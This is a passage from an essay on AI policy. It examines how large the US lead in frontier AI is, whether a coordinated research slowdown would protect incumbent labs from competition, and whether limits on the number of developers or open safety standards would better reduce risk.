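The length of the lead is also uncertain. In a reply to Abu Baker, StanislavKrym notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, reached a score on Epoch AI's index that an OpenAI model had first exceeded six months earlier. Other estimates run from about three months to ten, which would allow 6 to 20 months of development at half pace. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, and by how much. He thinks Amodei asserts, without really showing, that a small advantage in models would lead to military domination. In his view, manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

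Parrack likewise doubts that a few months' lead in research is the advantage that matters. If American companies capped research but kept deploying AI, they would still have nine times as much compute to run it on as Chinese developers. Chinese developers might match the best American model but be unable to run theirs at anything like the same scale. The argument is persuasive for ordinary economic and military uses, but weaker if a slightly better model could quickly improve itself, since the first country to build such a model might not need nine times as many chips.

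### Who gains from keeping others out?

Anything that protects the slowdown from newcomers also protects the leaders from competition. In the earlier research pact, four firms halved their research and each made €123 million a year. With free entry there would be seven firms, each making only about €16 million. Whatever its purpose, a barrier that kept out the other three would therefore be worth about €107 million a year to each of the original four, or nearly €430 million in total.

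Amodei presents this as an advantage of coordination, writing in September that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf notes that Anthropic, then in the lead, expected to tell investors that its potential market was worth over $30 trillion. The developer that is ahead when a slowdown begins has the most to gain from a rule that preserves everyone's position.

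Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported for NPR that critics expect smaller firms to suffer, fearing that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate those companies' power just as many others are trying to catch up. In the simple model, a slowdown instead lets newcomers in. Both can be right, because an agreement that binds only the leaders helps smaller firms, while one that comes with licences, closed models or tighter secrecy can leave them worse off than they were during the race.

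With less competition, customers would face higher prices and fewer choices. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that competition also helps security. Competition keeps established firms improving, according to the paper, and prevents a "digital monoculture", in which a country depends on a few similar systems and a single surprise can disrupt them all. CSET thinks the AI industry was already likely to become less competitive, because its supply chain and its dependence on scale favour large companies.

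The argument for accepting this cost is that additional frontier developers may be dangerous. If each would cause the expected harm of €200 million a year assumed earlier, keeping out three would prevent €600 million of expected harm a year. That is more than the barrier is worth to the incumbents, and society would also save what the three would have spent on entry. On these figures, a government might reasonably keep newcomers out even knowing this would enrich the incumbents.

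But the figures are based on the assumption that every developer is equally dangerous and that danger rises in proportion to their number. Four companies in a hurry may be more dangerous than seven careful ones. Amodei's own theory, the "race to the top", works only if Anthropic has rivals. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low and its progress also pushes others to build superintelligence faster.

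If the danger comes mainly from careless developers, a demanding standard open to anyone does more good than a limit on numbers. Meeting the standard is expensive, so it might still leave only a few firms, but a newcomer that met it could enter and compete for the leaders' profits. But if the danger comes from the race itself, even careful newcomers make matters worse, and the case for a fixed limit is stronger. A government that chose a limit could at least sell the places. In the example, it could charge each of the four firms up to €107 million a year without leaving them worse off than under free entry.
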